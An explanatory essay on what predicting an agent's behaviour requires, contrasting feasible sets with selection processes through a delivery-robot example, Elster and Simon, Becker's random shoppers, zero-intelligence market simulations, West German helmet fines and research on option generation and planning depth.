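# Feasible plans and chosen plans: what predicting an agent's behaviour requires

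## What is the difference between what an agent can do and what it will do?

What an agent can do depends on its circumstances, such as its strength, money, time, available tools and the law. What it will do also depends on how it picks among the available options. An *agent* is anything that acts toward a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for acting as events unfold, that aims at the goal. A *constraint* is anything that rules out plans or determines the resources they require. An agent's *feasible set* is all the plans it could carry out given its constraints. Its *selection process* is whatever in the agent determines which plan it follows, which may include goals, beliefs, habits, a search method or even chance.

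Take a delivery robot with 10 units of charge and four routes to the customer. The road uses 6 units and takes 20 minutes. The park uses 8 units and takes 12 minutes, the ramp 9 units and 15 minutes, the bridge 12 units and 7 minutes. The robot lacks the charge for the bridge, so three routes are feasible. A robot that minimises travel time goes through the park. One that minimises energy takes the road, and one that picks at random takes each open route a third of the time. The map and the battery are the same in all three cases. Now vary the charge:

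| Charge | Feasible routes | Fast robot | Thrifty robot | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 units | road | road | road | road |
| 10 units | road, park, ramp | park | road | each with probability 1/3 |
| 12 units | all four | bridge | road | each with probability 1/4 |

With 7 units of charge, an observer who knows the map and the charge can predict the route without knowing anything about the software. With 12 units, the fast robot crosses the bridge, while the thrifty one takes the same route as before.

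The ramp uses more charge than the park and takes longer, so a robot that prefers less of both will never choose it while the park is open, however it weighs time against energy. An observer can therefore rule out the ramp by assuming only that the robot has this preference. Without that assumption, the observer can't rule it out, because a robot that chooses at random still takes the ramp a third of the time.

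A robot can also overlook a route. The *considered set* holds the plans an agent actually examines, which may leave out feasible plans or include infeasible ones. If a fast robot's map omits the park, the robot takes the ramp. If the map wrongly lists the bridge at 9 units, the robot drives onto the bridge and runs out of charge.

### Elster's filters and Simon's scissors

In *Desires and Opportunities*, Jon Elster (1989) uses two filters to separate what a person can do from what they will do. He starts with all the actions the person might take in the abstract. The first filter, the person's physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints, leaves an "opportunity set". The second, which Elster calls a mechanism, determines which action in that set the person carries out. His main candidates for the mechanism are rational choice and social norms. For example, suppose a traveller paying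 for a meal in a town she will never revisit can afford to tip. She will keep the money if she acts from narrow self-interest and tip if she follows the social norm, but her opportunity set is the same in both cases.

Elster returned to the scheme in a later chapter with the same title, *Desires and Opportunities* (2007), which began with the everyday remark "He did the best he could." Desires define what counts as best for the agent, and opportunities define what he could do. These two are often enough to explain what he did, but sometimes the explanation also needs his beliefs. Elster also warned that desires and opportunities are not always independent.

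What an agent could do depends on what Elster (2015), in *Constraints*, called opportunities, which are external to the agent, and abilities, which are internal. Someone who owns a horse but cannot ride will probably fall off, and a skilled rider still needs a horse. Opportunity and ability combine more like a product than a sum, so advanced weapons may be worthless to untrained soldiers. In most of the cases Elster discusses, desire, opportunity and ability are each necessary for an action and jointly sufficient for it. A plan is therefore feasible only when the agent has both the opportunity and the ability to carry it out.

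In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, compared a theory of thinking to a pair of scissors, with the two factors as its blades. *The Functional Task Environment* (Gray, Neth and Schoelles, 2006) quotes their argument that such a theory "cannot predict behavior" unless it analyses both the structure of task environments and the limits on how rationally a thinker can adapt to them. A *task environment* is the part of the surroundings that matters for the task. For the robot, it includes the slope of the ramp but not the colour of the paving. Simon later described the blades as the structure of the environment and the "computational capabilities of the actor", in wording quoted in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness*.

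Predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing its computing ability, because finding the best plan is often much harder than carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts Simon's example of chess, in which a player who applied the standard game-theoretic method would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Any player can physically make any legal move, but two players with the same position and the same wish to win can still choose different moves, because each searches a different small part of the possibilities. Simon called decision-making under such limits of time, information and computing power *bounded rationality*. One of his models of it was *satisficing*, which means examining options until one is good enough, then stopping. A satisficing robot that accepts the first route under 16 minutes takes the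 ramp if its list puts the ramp ahead of the park.

Simon's scissors and Elster's filters divide the influences on behaviour somewhat differently. Elster includes the agent's desires in the mechanism that selects an action. Simon's cognitive blade contains limits on thinking, and the goal belongs largely to the environment, since the task determines which surroundings matter. The fast and thrifty robots have the same processor and the same streets, so they differ in their task environments on Newell and Simon's scheme, and in what selects the route on Elster's. Simon was also not fully consistent in how he used the scissors image. *A double-edged metaphor* (Petracca, 2024) finds three versions of bounded rationality in his work, one driven by cognition, one by the environment and one by the adaptation of each to the other. For predicting behaviour, it is simplest to put goals and computing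 limits together in the selection process, and to restrict the feasible set to what the agent could carry out if it tried. The border between the two remains open to argument, because some limits on what a robot can carry out, such as its battery, are also part of the robot.

### The idea in symbols

Economists who study random choice have a notation that fits. *Markov Stochastic Choice* (2024) defines a stochastic choice function as a rule $p$ that gives, for every menu and every option, the probability that the agent chooses that option from that menu. With the feasible set $F$ as the menu and plans $x$ as the options, the definition reads

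$$\sum_{x \in F} p(x, F) = 1, \qquad p(x, F) = 0 \ \text{ if } x \notin F.$$

The constraints determine $F$. The selection process is the function $p$, and applying $p$ to $F$ gives the behaviour. For the random robot, $p(x,F)$ is one divided by the number of feasible routes. For the fast robot, it is 1 for the quickest feasible route and 0 for the rest.

The function takes the whole set $F$ as an input because the probability of a plan can depend on what else is available. The fast robot takes the park with probability 1 at 10 units of charge and with probability 0 at 12, although the park is unchanged. An observer who recorded "this robot likes the park" would be describing only its choice among the plans available at 10 units.

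Other robots fall between the fast one and the thrifty one. Suppose a robot minimises minutes plus $w$ times the units of charge used, so that $w$ is the number of extra minutes it will accept to save one unit. With 10 units available, the park scores $12 + 8w$ and the road $20 + 6w$, so the robot takes the park when $w$ is below 4. With 12 units, the bridge also becomes feasible. It scores $7 + 12w$, which beats the park only when $w$ is below 1.25. A robot with $w = 2$ therefore takes the park at both charges. With 7 units, the robot takes the road for every value of $w$.

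Agents can usually decline to act, and *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) allows for this with a default alternative, choosing nothing, which receives whatever probability the listed options leave over. A robot with 7 units can take the road or stay in the depot, so "only the road is left" assumes that the robot sets out. The formula gives zero probability to completing an infeasible plan, but the agent may well attempt one. The robot with the faulty map attempts the bridge, but the plan it carries out is to drive partway across and stop, which was feasible.

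Most plans take many steps, and an early step can make later ones possible or impossible. Planning researchers describe such problems with *states*, the situations an agent can be in, and *actions*, each with *preconditions* that must hold before the agent can take it. The robot's state is its location and remaining charge, and the precondition for crossing the bridge is having 12 units of charge. A *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives the value to the agent of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is minus the minutes taken for the fast robot and minus the units used for the thrifty one. Together these make up a *Markov decision process*, a model that came out of operations research in the 1950s and now underlies reinforcement learning, the training of programs through rewards. "Markov"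 means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include charge, because location alone doesn't determine which actions the robot can still take.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the agent may encounter. The feasible set now consists of the policies that respect the preconditions. Even with only ten junctions and three open streets at each, it contains $3^{10}$, or 59,049, deterministic policies.

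A list of routes does not always show whether a rule for acting as events unfold is feasible. Suppose the park gate is sometimes locked, and the robot finds out only after spending 2 units and 3 minutes to reach it. Going back and taking the road brings the total to $2 + 2 + 6 = 10$ units and 26 minutes. "Try the park and fall back on the road" is thus feasible with 10 units but not with 9, even though 9 would be enough if the gate were open. If the gate is locked with probability $q$, this policy takes $12 + 14q$ minutes on average, which is less than the ramp's 15 only if $q$ is below about 0.21. A fast robot that estimates the risk at 30 per cent takes the ramp, and one that estimates it at 10 per cent tries the park, whatever the true risk, so these beliefs are part of the selection process. When an agent cannot observe the full state, modellers use a *partially observable* Markov decision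 process, in which the policy responds to the history of observations.

Transitions and preconditions describe the world, while the reward function describes what the agent is after. Textbooks often group the reward and transition functions together as the "model" of the environment, which is awkward for predicting behaviour. A complete Markov decision process determines which policies would score highest, but that isn't enough to predict what an agent will do, because the agent follows one of those policies only if its selection process can find it.

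### When the feasible set settles the matter

Constraints always let an observer predict what an agent will not do. With 10 units of charge, the robot will not cross the bridge, whoever programmed it. Only in special cases do constraints also let the observer predict what the agent will do with little further assumption. The clearest case is the robot with 7 units, which has only one plan left, so the observer only has to assume that it tries to deliver.

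An agent's choice can be obvious even when several plans are feasible. Suppose roadworks increase the charge needed for the road to 9 units. With 10 units, the robot can still take the road, the park or the ramp, but the park is now the quickest of the three and uses the least charge, so the fast robot, the thrifty robot and every robot in between will take it. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) provides a general way to describe such cases. It models choice with a library of decision rules, each of which picks one option from the menus where it applies. If all the rules an observer finds plausible pick the same option, the observer can predict the choice without knowing which rule the agent uses. But the observer must first judge that random choice is not a plausible rule, and that is a judgement about the agent. The rules may also stop agreeing if the battery holds more charge. With 12 units,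 the fast robot would take the bridge again.

Asking a less specific question can also make prediction possible. Before the roadworks, every route feasible with 10 units used 6 to 9 of them, so any robot that delivered arrived with 1 to 4 left. An observer who only wants to know whether the robot can power its lights on arrival may not need to know its route.

Economists long worked as if constraints settled much of what an agent would do. In *Bounded Rationality in Social Science*, Simon (2000) caricatured their principle as predicting the shape of jello by studying the mould and ignoring the jello. But their predictions need more than the constraints. The economist must also supply a *utility function*, the numbers that say how much each outcome is worth to the agent, and assume that the agent maximises it. Simon's counterexample was a set of tournaments in which researchers, many of them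 game theorists, submitted programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The entrants faced the same rules but submitted widely different strategies, which shows that the rational strategy was not obvious even to experts.

Researchers who test AI systems have also found that knowing what a system can do is not enough to predict what it will do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines *capability* as what a system can do and *propensity* as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates propensity with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with probability 50 per cent and $500 with probability 1 per cent, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. Any system that can read the question can give any of the three answers, so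 its choice depends on its attitude to risk. The researchers built benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capability profiles but different propensities differed predictably in how well they performed tasks. Capability is also narrower than the feasible set, because it corresponds only to Elster's ability. A system that can write a working attack on a bank's computers still needs a connection to the bank to carry it out.

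Scholars disagree about how much weight to give choice and constraints. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), Elster holds that choice has greater explanatory power. Harold Kincaid objected in a review that social scientists regularly explain what individuals do by taking the institutions around them as given. He cited the economist Gary Becker's demonstration that even people who choose at random within a budget obey the law of demand. Kincaid's objection is a good one for markets, but it doesn't extend to a single shopper, because her budget can make her buy less when prices rise without determining what she buys.

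## How much behaviour can be predicted from constraints alone?

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. The ant turns aside for a ridge of sand, goes round a pebble, and leaves a long, crooked track that is hard to describe. Simon attributed the crookedness to the beach. The ant has only a rough sense of where its nest lies and deals with each obstacle as it comes. He added that another small creature with a home in the same place might well leave a very similar track.

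This is a claim about where the complexity of the path comes from. To predict the path, an observer with a perfect map of the beach would still need to know where the nest is and roughly how ants get around obstacles, since an ant that always passed pebbles on the left would leave a different track from one that always passed them on the right. The example supports the claim that a description of the ant can be very short compared with a description of the sand.

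Simon stated the condition more exactly in 1959, using the example of a bowl of molasses, in a passage that Langlois (1985) quotes in *Rationality, institutions, and explanation*. If the bowl stands still, an observer who knows its shape can work out where the molasses will settle, because any liquid comes to rest with its centre of gravity as low as possible. If someone keeps tilting the bowl, the observer also needs to know how molasses flows. Simon thought the same was true of organisms. Once an organism has adapted perfectly to its surroundings, its behaviour depends only on the surroundings and its goal, so an observer needs to know both to predict it. In a complex or fast-changing environment, the observer must also know a good deal about how the organism adapts.

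### Shoppers who choose at random

Gary Becker also tried to predict behaviour without assuming a goal. In his 1962 paper *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, he set out to show that the law of demand (people buy less of a good when its price rises) follows from shoppers' budgets, however they decide what to buy. Kincaid used this demonstration against Elster.

Suppose a shopper spends her whole income $I$ on two goods, $x$ and $y$, with prices $p_x$ and $p_y$. She picks at random the fraction $\alpha$ of her income that goes on $x$, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, sets the problem up in this way. Her purchases are

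$$x = \frac{\alpha I}{p_x}, \qquad y = \frac{(1-\alpha) I}{p_y},$$

and since $\alpha$ averages one half, her average purchase of $x$ is

$$E[x] = \frac{I}{2p_x}.$$

With an income of 100 and a price of 2, she buys anything from 0 to 50 units, and 25 on average. If the price rises to 4, she can buy at most 25 and buys 12.5 on average, although nothing about her has changed and she may not have noticed the new price.

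Now compare a shopper who maximises the utility function $U = \sqrt{xy}$. The best she can do at any prices is to spend exactly half her income on each good, so she buys 25 units at the old price and 12.5 at the new one. Her purchases match the random shopper's averages at every price. Peck also simulated the random shoppers on a spreadsheet, with these results:

| Price of $x$ | Most she can buy | Random shopper, expected average | Utility maximiser | Peck's simulated average |
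|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 42.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

Average purchases fall as the price rises, but many individual shoppers sometimes buy more. Of the 14 simulated shoppers whose purchases Peck lists, 8 bought more at a higher price at least once. When the price rises from 2 to 4, a shopper who buys $x'$ units at the new price has an $x'/50$ chance of having bought fewer at the old one, because her old purchase was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 50. The average of $x'$ is 12.5, so the chance that a random shopper buys more after the price doubles is 12.5/50, or one in four.

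These exceptions average out across many shoppers. The drop in one shopper's purchases averages 12.5 units, with a standard deviation of about 16. The average drop across 100 independent shoppers has a standard deviation of only about 1.6, so a rise in average purchases is extremely unlikely.

Becker also considered the opposite extreme, shoppers who try to repeat their last purchase. To isolate the effect of the price, he compensated shoppers for the loss of buying power. Suppose $y$ costs 1, the price of $x$ rises from 2 to 4, and income rises from 100 to 150, just enough to keep the old average bundle of 25 $x$ and 50 $y$ affordable. Random shoppers now buy 18.75 units of $x$ on average instead of 25. Habitual shoppers who used to buy 25 units or fewer can still afford their old bundles. The others can't, and nobody can buy more than 37.5 units. If the old purchases were spread evenly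 from 0 to 50, the half who keep their old bundles buy 12.5 units on average and the half who must change buy at most 37.5, so the overall average can't exceed the old 25. It falls unless every displaced shopper spends all her money on $x$.

The random shopper has since become a standard alternative hypothesis in laboratory tests of utility theory. Economists often defend the theory by saying that people choose *as if* they maximised utility, even though nobody consciously does so. In *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, Moscati and Tubaro (2011) surveyed six experiments on individual demand that tested the theory against Becker's random choice. They judged the as-if defence weak in several senses and concluded that it had also badly influenced how researchers designed such experiments.

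An experiment of this kind needs a rival hypothesis because random choices often look consistent. Take the two budgets just described. A shopper contradicts herself if she picks a different bundle on each budget when she could have afforded both bundles on either. Half the bundles on the old budget line are still affordable on the new one, and a third of the bundles on the new line were affordable on the old. A shopper who picks at random on both therefore contradicts herself with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$, and passes the test five times out of six.

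### What Becker still had to assume

The budget alone limits the shopper to at most 50 units at the old price and 25 at the new one, but it doesn't rule out buying more after the price rises. Suppose shoppers admire expensive things and raise the share of income they spend on $x$ from 30 to 70 per cent when the price goes from 2 to 4. They then buy 17.5 units instead of 15, which they can easily afford. Peck rules this out by requiring that the distribution of $\alpha$ not depend on prices or income. This condition is mild and holds for any average share, not just one half, but it is still a condition on how people choose. Becker's achievement was to replace a strong assumption about the chooser with a much weaker one.

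A budget also doesn't determine which purchase a household cuts when money runs short. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, cites a study of 2,100 households in the Philippines between 2003 and 2006. In households with a smoker, buying a mobile phone cut tobacco use per adult by about a third, or roughly a pack of cigarettes a month. The researchers' explanation was that these households had spent their tobacco money on calls. If so, the budget explains why they had to cut something, but not why they cut tobacco instead of food or clothes. An observer who knew only their incomes and the price of a phone could not have predicted that choice.

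Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" (quoted in Sundstrom 2014). Sundstrom accepts this if "rational" means that average demand slopes downwards. It is false if "rational" means that the market gives people what they want, since a shopper who fills her basket at random may go home with things she has no use for. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that if budgets produce the demand curve whatever shoppers want, economists can't infer people's welfare from market prices and quantities. Shalizi also thought Becker had shown that institutions produce the regularities in markets, because the way a society is organised stops consumers from overspending and firms from making losses for ever. With different institutions, the same people might produce different regularities.

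Israel Kirzner's objection, published later in 1962, concerned where prices come from. Becker's shoppers react to a price that somebody else has set. Kirzner accepted that they could behave however erratically Becker liked, but only because sellers were noticing changed conditions and adjusting their prices. In the later exchange, which Langlois traces, Becker answered that irrational firms would also move the price in the right direction. He argued that when a price is too high for firms to sell all they want, their opportunities shrink and the average price falls. Kirzner replied that in the short run a firm can ask any price it likes, so nothing pushes the average price of irrational firms towards the level at which supply meets demand.

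Over a longer period, unprofitable firms go bankrupt, which limits the prices that survive. Langlois thinks this helps Becker less than it might seem. If firms set prices at random, those with high prices have no systematic tendency to fail first. Bankruptcy also depends on creditors noticing that a firm isn't paying and deciding to act. Kirzner seems to have had the stronger argument, because Becker had explained how demand responds to a price change but not why the price changes.

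### Traders with "zero intelligence"

Half a century after the exchange, Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) argued in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that Kirzner's objection fails. Their evidence was a simulated market from Gode and Sunder (1993), *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, in which the rules of trading moved prices without any intelligent traders.

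Gode and Sunder used a *continuous double auction*, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time. A trade takes place as soon as a bid meets the lowest ask or an ask meets the highest bid. Each buyer has a value, which is how much the item is worth to that buyer, and each seller has a cost. Human traders in such auctions quickly reach the price at which supply equals demand. Gode and Sunder replaced them with programs that named prices at random. One group could name any price in a wide range. In the second, constrained group, a buyer could not bid above its value and a seller could not ask less than its cost.

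To compare the groups, they measured *allocative efficiency*, the share of the largest possible total gain that the traders obtain. If a buyer who values an item at 100 buys it from a seller whose cost is 40, their combined gain is 60, whatever the price. The constrained programs reached nearly 100 per cent efficiency, but the unconstrained ones did not. Gode and Sunder concluded that the structure of the auction produces most of its efficiency, and that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary".

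Gode and Sunder's result has been very influential, but Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject both halves of the conclusion. They first dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the constraint as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A real budget stops a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but she can still bid more than the item is worth to her unless that is all the money she has. To prevent such bids, an exchange would have to find out what each buyer privately thinks the goods are worth, which she could lie about, then search her for any money beyond that amount and confiscate it.

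The difficulty grows when a buyer wants two items. Suppose the first is worth 100 to her and the second 60, and she brings 160. A limit on her total spending would let her bid 150 for the first item and lose 50 on it. To keep the programs efficient, the rule has to limit each bid to the value of that item, so it isn't just a budget limit. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule is a form of *individual rationality*, which means taking part only in trades that leave one no worse off. On this reading, Gode and Sunder's comparison shows nearly the opposite of what they thought it did, because both groups traded under the same auction rules and only the group that refused losing trades was efficient.

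In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the values and could block every losing bid, so the rule against such bids might be part of the market. On an ordinary exchange, nobody else knows the buyer's value, so Gjerstad and Shachat are right that the restraint has to come from the buyer. This restraint takes only a little rationality, though. The constrained programs don't try to get a good price and they learn nothing from one trade to the next, yet they still collect a remarkable share of the available gain.

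Constraints alone predict prices much less well than they predict efficiency. High efficiency doesn't require a settled price, because the buyer and seller in the example gain 60 between them whether the price is 45 or 95. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how widely prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 in 150 simulated periods with constrained random traders, compared with 1.70 in the later periods of five sessions with people. They describe an imaginary wheat exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and a third pays $736, with similar swings every day. Nobody would say the price there had converged, even if the day's last trade was near the right level.

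Adding a little learning nearly closes the gap. In an earlier model of Gjerstad's, each trader uses recent bids, asks and trades to estimate how likely others are to accept a given price, and names the price with the highest expected gain. The median standard deviation in that model was 1.74, almost the same as for people. The simulations therefore don't answer Kirzner's objection to Becker. Traders who merely avoid losses can realise most of the gains from trade, but prices in these markets converged only when traders learned from what they saw.

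### Motorcycle thieves and helmet laws

Another limit of Becker's argument is that it doesn't extend to penalties, which affect only people who anticipate them, whereas a budget changes the behaviour even of people who ignore it, because it removes options. Marcus Shera illustrates this on Econlib with a mugger who stops a pedestrian. The pedestrian can open his wallet or keep walking, and if he keeps walking the mugger may shoot him. A pedestrian who thinks ahead opens his wallet. One who chooses at random is just as likely to keep walking as he would be without the mugger, because the threat makes walking on dangerous but not impossible.

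West Germany unintentionally tested how a helmet fine affects motorcycle theft. It had required motorcyclists to wear helmets since 1976, but only introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without one in 1980. After that, a thief who rode off without a helmet was likely to attract police attention. In *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989), Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott report that recorded motorcycle thefts fell by almost two-thirds, from about 153,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986.

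The fines changed the thieves' circumstances, but knowing this would not have been enough to predict the fall in thefts, because a thief could still steal a motorcycle if he brought a helmet. Helmets are cheap and easy to carry, and a determined thief would have adapted within a week. If most thieves had been that determined, the number of thefts would have stayed about the same. The size of the fall suggests that many thieves did not plan ahead and took a motorcycle when they came across an easy one, which resembles the satisficing that Simon described.

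Thieves could also have switched to other vehicles. Car thefts rose from about 64,000 to about 70,000 over the same six years, which would account for only about 6 per cent of the missing motorcycle thefts even if every extra car thief had previously stolen motorcycles. Bicycle thefts rose to about 450,000 in 1982, then fell to about 300,000, below their starting level. A bicycle is a poor substitute for a motorcycle, and stealing a car takes different skills, so some of the alternatives may have been less open than they look. Still, the law left every thief several options, and his choice depended on how much he wanted a motorcycle and how far ahead he thought, so an official forecasting the effect of the fines in 1980 would have needed some idea of both.

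### Situations with one exit

The philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis called situations in which such knowledge is unnecessary *single-exit* situations. As Langlois explains the term, the agent is free to do as she likes, but only one course of action is reasonable. The delivery robot with 10 units of charge was in a single-exit situation after the roadworks, when the park was both the quickest route and the one that used the least charge. Latsis compared a car's suspension with a parachutist's legs. They are built quite differently, but in some situations both act as shock absorbers, and someone who wants to know only how the load lands can ignore the difference.

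Latsis's main example was a firm under perfect competition, where so many firms sell the same product that none of them can influence its price. Suppose the price is 10, and a firm can get its cost per unit down to 10 only by making exactly 100 units. At any other output, its cost per unit is higher and it loses money. Whether the owner wants to be rich or famous or just to keep the staff employed, the firm has to make 100 units to stay in business without outside help. When a few large firms dominate a market, however, each can survive with several pricing policies. The best one depends on what its rivals do, so finding it is a problem for the theory of strategic equilibrium. Latsis thought economists were wrong to treat markets of this kind as if they also had a single exit, meaning only one course of action that lets a firm survive.

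Langlois also warns that an optimisation problem has only one exit, or solution, because the economist has already decided which goals and options to include. The economist can easily leave out options that the agent really has. If the agent can redefine the problem, for example by inventing a cheaper process or leaving for another industry, the prediction may fail even though every step of the calculation was correct.

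Debra Satz and John Ferejohn used a similar idea in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) to explain why economists' theory of the firm has done better than their theory of the consumer. Both theories assume an agent that maximises something, but in their view rational-choice explanations work best where the surrounding structure leaves agents little choice, and it leaves firms much less choice than consumers. A firm that persistently ignores profit in a competitive market goes out of business, so an observer can predict how the surviving firms behave without assuming that their managers care about profit or are good at calculating it. Satz and Ferejohn saw the same contrast in politics, where competition for office constrains parties much more than it constrains voters.

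This kind of pressure takes time to work. The economist Armen Alchian described it in 1950 as a filter that lets through firms with positive profits, whether those profits come from foresight, imitation or luck. In the meantime, a firm with savings or a patient bank can charge foolish prices for years, so predicting what that particular firm will do next month requires knowing who runs it. Shoppers face hardly any such filter, because a household that spends its grocery money badly still has an income the following month and can keep choosing the same way for the rest of its life.

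## When several plans are feasible, how does an agent settle on one?

When constraints leave several plans open, an agent still has to think of some of them, work out the result of each, compare the results, stop comparing, and keep to the plan it picked.

### Three searches of the same streets

Suppose the delivery robot moves to another part of town, where it has enough charge for every route. Its goal is to reach the customer quickly. From the depot it can drive to the church, the market or the station, and from each of those there are two routes to the customer.

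| Route | Minutes for each leg | Total |
|---|---|---|
| church, quay | 4 + 5 + 12 | 21 |
| church, school | 4 + 6 + 8 | 18 |
| market, school | 6 + 5 + 8 | 19 |
| market, mill | 6 + 4 + 6 | 16 |
| station, mill | 5 + 7 + 6 | 18 |
| station, tunnel | 5 + 4 + 4 | 13 |

A robot that uses *exhaustive search* adds up the time for all six routes and takes the quickest, through the station and the tunnel. This is how the "economic man" of traditional theory decides. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described him as having extensive knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the best alternative. Comparing six routes takes little computation, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with every extra step. If each side in a chess game has about 30 moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means examining $30^4$,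 or 810,000, sequences, and looking six moves ahead raises that to 729 million.

*Greedy search* avoids most of this work by using a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how promising a position is. Suppose the robot's heuristic is the straight-line distance to the customer. The church is 500 metres from the customer, the market 700 and the station 900, so the robot drives to the church. From there it can go to the quay or the school, which are 200 and 300 metres from the customer. It picks the quay, where the road makes a long detour around the water. The robot has compared only five distances, but it has taken the slowest of the six routes and arrives after 21 minutes.

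A satisficing robot needs a cut-off, which Simon called the *aspiration level*, as Competition Policy International notes in its introduction to a reprint of his 1955 paper. With a cut-off of 17 minutes, a robot that works down the table rejects three routes and takes the fourth, a 16-minute trip through the market and the mill, without examining the tunnel route. If it worked up from the bottom, it would examine the tunnel route first and take it. Working down the table with a cut-off of 18 minutes, it would go by the church and the school. With a cut-off of 12, it would have to accept a slower trip or stay in the depot.

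The three robots have the same map, battery and goal, and each takes a different feasible route. An observer who worked out the quickest route would correctly predict only one of them. To predict the other two, the observer must know the greedy robot's heuristic and the satisficing robot's cut-off and the order of its list.

Some shortcuts carry no risk of missing the best plan. Suppose the robot can cover at most 200 metres a minute and has already found the 13-minute route. A trip by the station reaches the mill after 12 minutes with 400 metres still to go, so it would take at least 14 minutes. The robot can drop it without checking the last leg. Computer scientists call this *pruning*. It requires a reliable limit on how good the rest of a plan could be, which people planning a journey or a meal rarely have.

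### Which options come to mind

The robot reads its routes off a map, but someone deciding what to cook has no ready list of options. In an earlier version of his paper, Simon (1953) observed that models of rational choice commonly take the set of alternatives as given. People have to produce the alternatives themselves, and they don't do it by listing everything they could do. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* shows how absurd such a list would be, since it would include standing on your head, buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight cans.

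Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, proposed that people use two kinds of value. A stored, general impression of how good an action has been in the past, such as "steak is good", quickly brings a few options to mind. People then work out how good each of those options would be on this occasion, and may rule out steak because tonight's guest is a vegetarian.

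To separate general liking from suitability for the occasion, the researchers asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had crossed their minds and rated each one. Of these dishes, 66 per cent scored above the midpoint for how much the person liked them in general. For how well they suited that evening, 49 per cent scored above the midpoint and a third scored below it. Of the dishes people chose, 85 per cent scored above the midpoint for suitability and about 3 per cent scored below it.

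These ratings came from the participants' own memories and tastes, so Morris and colleagues also built a task in which they controlled the values. They gave each month a random value between 1 and 12 points and had people learn the values by choosing between pairs of months. Then they asked participants to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. May is the best answer. Participants knew the points no longer mattered, but months worth more points were still more likely to come to mind. In the first of these experiments, the fitted odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 40 per cent higher than for a 1-point month. Once a month had come to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether the person chose it, while its third letter had a large effect.

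An option's value has a modest effect on whether people think of it, and the effect may depend on gains. When every month lost points instead of earning them, months with smaller losses were not noticeably more likely to come to mind. In the original task, the worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, so an option may come to mind partly because it stands out.

A simulation shows why relying on general impressions can help an agent even though they are sometimes wrong. The agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating one action for the present situation takes 1 unit, carrying one out takes 25, and recalling a general impression takes none. An agent that evaluates every action can act only once. An agent that relies on general impressions alone can act 41 times, but often badly. An agent that recalls five promising actions and evaluates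 only those can act 34 times. In simulations by Morris and colleagues, the best number of actions to consider was between 2 and 12 whenever general impressions were an imperfect guide to the situation. Participants in the experiments typically reported considering 2 to 4 options.

An observer who knows what a cook can make and what her dentist has forbidden may still predict the wrong dinner, because the cook may not think of the best dish. Knowing her usual favourites would help, even on an evening when they are unsuitable.

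### How far people look ahead

Most plans involve several steps, and an agent can miss a good plan by giving up on it too early. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 people moved between six boxes on a screen. At each box they chose between two keys, which led to different boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed sum. After learning the layout, they had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves. Eight moves allow $2^8$, or 256, sequences. Some moves won or lost 20 pence, a few won 140, and others carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group.

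An agent can reduce the work of planning by no longer considering a sequence once it reaches a large loss. In the 140-pence group this cost no money, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. In the 70-pence group it was expensive, because the best sequence often went through the loss to reach the 140-pence gain behind it.

The researchers modelled this habit by changing how much a person's estimate of a move counts the future. In the notation used earlier for rewards, states and actions, the estimated value of move $a$ from box $s$ is

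$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + (1-\gamma)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next box and $\gamma$ is the chance that the person stops looking ahead there. Someone who always thinks to the end has $\gamma = 0$. The model allowed one value of $\gamma$ after large losses and another after all other moves. Suppose a move loses 70 pence and the next wins 140. The pair is really worth 70 pence, but to someone with $\gamma = 0.6$ after a large loss it looks like $-70 + 0.4 \times 140 = -14$, which is worse than breaking even.

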